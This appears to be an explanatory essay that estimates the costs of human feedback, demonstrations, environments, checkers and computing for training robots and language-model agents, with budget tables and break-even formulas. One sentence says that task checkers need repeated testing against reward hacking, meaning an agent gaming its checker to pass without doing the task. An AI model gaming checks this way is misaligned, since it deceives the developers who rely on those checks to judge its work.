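In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run with 5,000 labels. Labeling took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a machine that rented for around $700 a month, so computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labels. At higher wages, reducing the number of labels is still worthwhile, since five hours of labeling costs $155 at $31 an hour and $430 at $86 an hour.

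The budget below is for a new behaviour like the backflip, with 900 comparisons at four seconds each. The engineers' hours, the length of each check and the amount of repair work are assumptions. The computing cost is the Atari figure, because the 2017 study did not give one for the simulated robots.

| Item | Paid | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling software connected to the simulator | Once | 40 engineer hours | $4,000 |
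| Instructions and a pilot | Per task | 4 engineer hours | $400 |
| 900 comparisons | Per label | 1 hour | $31 |
| Repeating 90 comparisons with a second person | Per label | 6 minutes | $3 |
| Ten checks of 200 attempts, 10 seconds each | Per task | 5.6 hours | $172 |
| Repairing one fault, with 450 new comparisons | Per task | 2 engineer hours and 30 minutes of labelling | $216 |
| Two training runs | Per task | – | $50 |

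The first behaviour costs $4,872, and the original 900 comparisons account for less than 1% of that. Each additional behaviour costs $872, so a team that trains ten pays an average of $1,272 each. Raising the labellers' pay from $31 to $86 would increase the cost of an additional behaviour by 45%, while free computing would reduce it by only 6%. The largest savings would come from reusing the software and shortening the checks, for example by having a program count how often the robot falls over.

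### Waiting, recording and managing labellers

People may also spend paid time waiting for something to judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested an older method, ReQueST, in which software searches for informative clips, collects labels on them, retrains the reward model and searches again. Generating one 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The best version needed 75 clips, so the person spent 242 minutes waiting and 102 minutes labelling. If the wait is paid, each label takes 5.6 seconds of paid time instead of 1.66. The person can do something else during each wait, but nobody can prepare all the clips in advance because later clips depend on earlier labels.

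Their own method avoided the wait, but it needed a simulator trained on 600 games that the researchers had played with a keyboard and recorded. A game as long as those takes about 30 seconds in the simulator. If the original games ran at the same pace, they took about five hours to play, while the comparisons took 66 minutes. Training the simulator took another ten hours on one graphics processor.

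The version with potholes and other cars needed 800 recorded games, 60 drives in the simulator, 1,500 comparisons at about nine seconds each and 42 hours of processor time. At the same pace, the human time is about 11 hours, nearly two-thirds of it spent on the original recordings. A company that already has recordings from its own vehicles avoids much of this work. The recordings and simulator can be reused for every later task in the same environment, so they belong in F, not P.

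Labellers also have to be available at the right times. In the 2017 experiments, contractors labelled at uneven rates instead of keeping to the planned schedule, and Christiano and colleagues attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who did this. They also suspect that uneven labelling, and inconsistency between contractors on the same run, explain some of the gap between human and simulated labels on Atari. Five hours of labelling spread over a day of training may therefore require several people working in shifts.

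Buying labels from a vendor adds more delays. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract for human preference data on language models as costing about $500,000 and delivering a batch each week for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then adjust them using the early batches, so the buyer will probably discard more of the early data. Buyers have to book work in demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. If the training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they can become outdated.

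Collecting more labels doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as good. OpenTrain's guide cites a benchmark study which found that people reach only 60% to 70% accuracy on some sets of preferences. The guide recommends that, if agreement in the pilot is poor, teams improve the instructions before hiring more labellers. Having an engineer spend a few hours on the instructions costs much less than relabelling an entire dataset.

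### Robot operators, resets and equipment

On a physical robot, labelling can take far less time than staying with the robot while it trains. Singh and colleagues needed only 25 answers during the 90 minutes a robot practised pushing a mug. If each answer took as long as one of the driving labels, the person spent about 42 seconds answering. At $31 an hour, that time costs 36 cents, but a labeller who has to stay for the whole session costs $47. Sending the questions to someone's phone would remove most of that cost, unless the robot also needs a person to put objects back or stop it in an emergency.

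Demonstrations have a similar overhead. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a system in which an operator moves two small robot arms and two larger ones copy the movements. The whole system cost less than $20,000. They recorded 50 demonstrations for most tasks, each lasting 8 to 14 seconds. Collecting 10 to 20 minutes of usable data per task took 30 to 60 minutes, about three times as long, because the operator had to reset the scene and sometimes made mistakes.

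The same ratio can give a first estimate for larger projects. The clothes-folding robot of Xu and colleagues stopped improving after about 120 hours of demonstrations. At three hours of work per hour of demonstrations, those would take 360 hours and cost about $11,000 at $31 an hour. The 1,500 hours of demonstrations in the title of their paper would take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The ratio could be quite different for clothes, since crumpling a shirt for the next attempt is quick but finding new shirts takes longer.

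Moving between places adds further costs. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes a dataset of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 564 scenes. Fifty people collected them over 12 months, but the recordings total only 350 hours, an average of seven hours per person. A team that wants varied data should therefore budget for travel, setting up scenes and recruiting operators, as well as recorded hours.

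The physical effort that Merker and colleagues measured may also limit how long an operator can work in a day. A person who provides corrections also spends time supervising the robot while it works by itself. At the rates in the box-folding project, an hour of supervision produced only 9 to 18 minutes of corrections.

### Prices for language-model agents

The agent's equipment is an environment, such as a copy of a website or an office program. SemiAnalysis reported that a website copy often has a one-time cost of about $20,000. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected prices from 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers, one of whom mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it is used for 200, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000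 copy adds $1,500.

Each task also needs an instruction and a checker. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to gave a price range of $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Suppliers said quality control was the main difficulty in producing more tasks, because checkers need many rounds of testing against reward hacking.

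Much cheaper environments exist. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system called AutoEnv, which has language models write environments for about $4 each. The objection to buying the cheapest tasks is that the agent still has to practise on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated the cost of practice from three numbers:

tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per task

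A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers use it in five runs. Erdil and colleagues run a company that sells environments, so they benefit from high task prices. Their figure of 500,000 tokens was also a forecast for a year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the task costs $96 per run, or $480 over five runs. Even then, a single run on a faulty $4 environment wastes $96, which is 24 times the environment's price.

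A task that is too hard can also waste computing, because if all 64 attempts fail, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The people Barber and Denain interviewed generally wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, all 64 attempts still fail 27% of the time. One person suggested dropping tasks once the agent succeeds about 70% of the time, so a long project requires continually buying harder ones.

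Human work can cost far more than computing when attempts are short. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang examined SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Computing cost $360, and they estimated that the 600 expert annotations cost $60,000. They assumed $100 per annotation, but even at $10, the annotations would cost about 17 times as much as computing. Computing cost 60 cents per annotation, compared with $480 per task in the forecast by Erdil and colleagues. Whether human work or computing costs more therefore depends mainly on how long each attempt is and how many attempts the agent makes.

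### A budget for a language-model agent

Suppose a team wants an agent to do office work in one web application and plans 200 training tasks. The table compares three ways to supervise the agent, assuming the prices above and 100,000 tokens per attempt.

With checkers, the team buys 200 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. An expert then spends two hours on each task, without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be solved.

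If the team uses comparisons, experts spend half an hour writing each of the 200 instructions and ten minutes judging each pair of transcripts. The team needs 5,000 usable comparisons and expects to discard a fifth of those it collects, so it pays for 6,250. Experts also make 500 repeat comparisons to measure agreement.

With transcripts, experts write the same instructions and record 1,000 of their own attempts, which take two hours each. Other experts spend half an hour reviewing each recording.

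| Cost | Checkers | Comparisons | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the application | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tasks, judgments and recordings | $40,000–$400,000 | $98,200 | $180,600 |
| Checking | $34,400 | $7,200 | $43,000 |
| Computing | $57,600 | $76,400 | $4,500 |
| **Total** | **$152,000–$512,000** | **$202,000** | **$248,000** |
| Total if expert pay doubles | $226,000–$946,000 | $307,000 | $472,000 |
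| Total if computing costs 90% less | $100,000–$460,000 | $133,000 | $244,000 |

The computing cost for the first two methods covers three training runs, each with 64 attempts per task. The comparisons also require generating 12,500 attempts for experts to judge. Training on transcripts is much cheaper because the model goes through existing text three times instead of producing new attempts. The row for doubled pay assumes that the price of tasks also doubles, since most of that price pays for skilled work.

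The cost estimates for checkers vary so widely that a team should get a quote before comparing the methods on cost. The money also buys different things, since transcripts can help even a model that never succeeds by itself.

The price per comparison is also uncertain. *The Economics of Alignment* uses a range of $0.30 to $0.67 for a human comparison between two texts. That may suit short chatbot answers, but it is too low when an expert has to read two long transcripts and check the files the agents changed. Ten minutes of an expert's time costs $14.33, more than 20 times the upper figure. Vendors may also prefer larger customers, in which case a team that wants only 5,000 comparisons has to recruit and manage the experts itself.

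Using a language model to grade each attempt adds to the computing bill. OpenAI bills for its reinforcement fine-tuning service by time, and its usage records include the tokens used by model graders. If a grader reads the whole transcript at a tenth of the agent's price per token, it adds about 10% to the cost of the attempts.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running models at a fixed level of capability falls fast. A team can lose some or all of this saving if it switches to a stronger model or gives the agent longer tasks. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that transcripts were growing fivefold each year. If the price per token fell by 90% while transcripts became five times as long, computing would still cost half as much as before.

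### When a shared tool pays for itself

A sensor, reward model or checker costs money to build but can reduce the labelling for every task that uses it. It pays for itself once the number of tasks reaches

F / (L − m)

where F is the cost of building it, L is the cost of labelling one task without it, and m is what each task still costs with it. If m is as large as L, the tool never pays for itself.

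The examples below use the same wages as before, with assumed amounts of work:

- A sensor costs $3,000 and takes an engineer 40 hours to install. Each new task then needs half an hour of programming. Without the sensor, a labeller spends an hour photographing successful outcomes and three hours beside the robot.
- A shared reward model takes 200 engineer hours, 10,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each and $1,000 of computing. Each new task then needs 200 comparisons to test the model, whereas a separate reward model would need 1,000.
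- A checker for one office application takes 200 engineer hours, then two hours for each task. Without it, each task needs 25 expert comparisons at ten minutes each.

| Shared tool | Cost to build | Cost per task with it | Cost per task without it | Tasks to break even | If labellers' pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | $7,000 | $50 | $124 | 95 | 36 |
| Reward model | $23,600 | $52 | $258 | 115 | 64 |
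| Checker | $20,000 | $200 | $358 | 127 | 39 |

Higher pay for labellers makes shared tools more attractive, but the effect is smaller for the reward model because it needs labels too. The checker's break-even point depends on the ratio of engineers' pay to labellers' pay, so if engineers' pay also doubles, it returns to 127 tasks.

These numbers are sensitive to small changes in the cost per task. If each new task requires an extra hour of repairs to the checker, the saving falls from $158 to $58 and the break-even point rises to about 340 tasks. The sensor's advantage disappears if somebody has to stand beside the robot anyway to reset it. Labelling then adds only the hour of photography and a couple of minutes of answers, which cost about $32, less than the $50 of programming.

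Cheaper computing has little direct effect on the break-even point, since the agent has to practise under either method. But it encourages teams to train more often. If each run needs fresh comparisons, the checker breaks even after 23 tasks with three runs, and after six tasks with ten runs.
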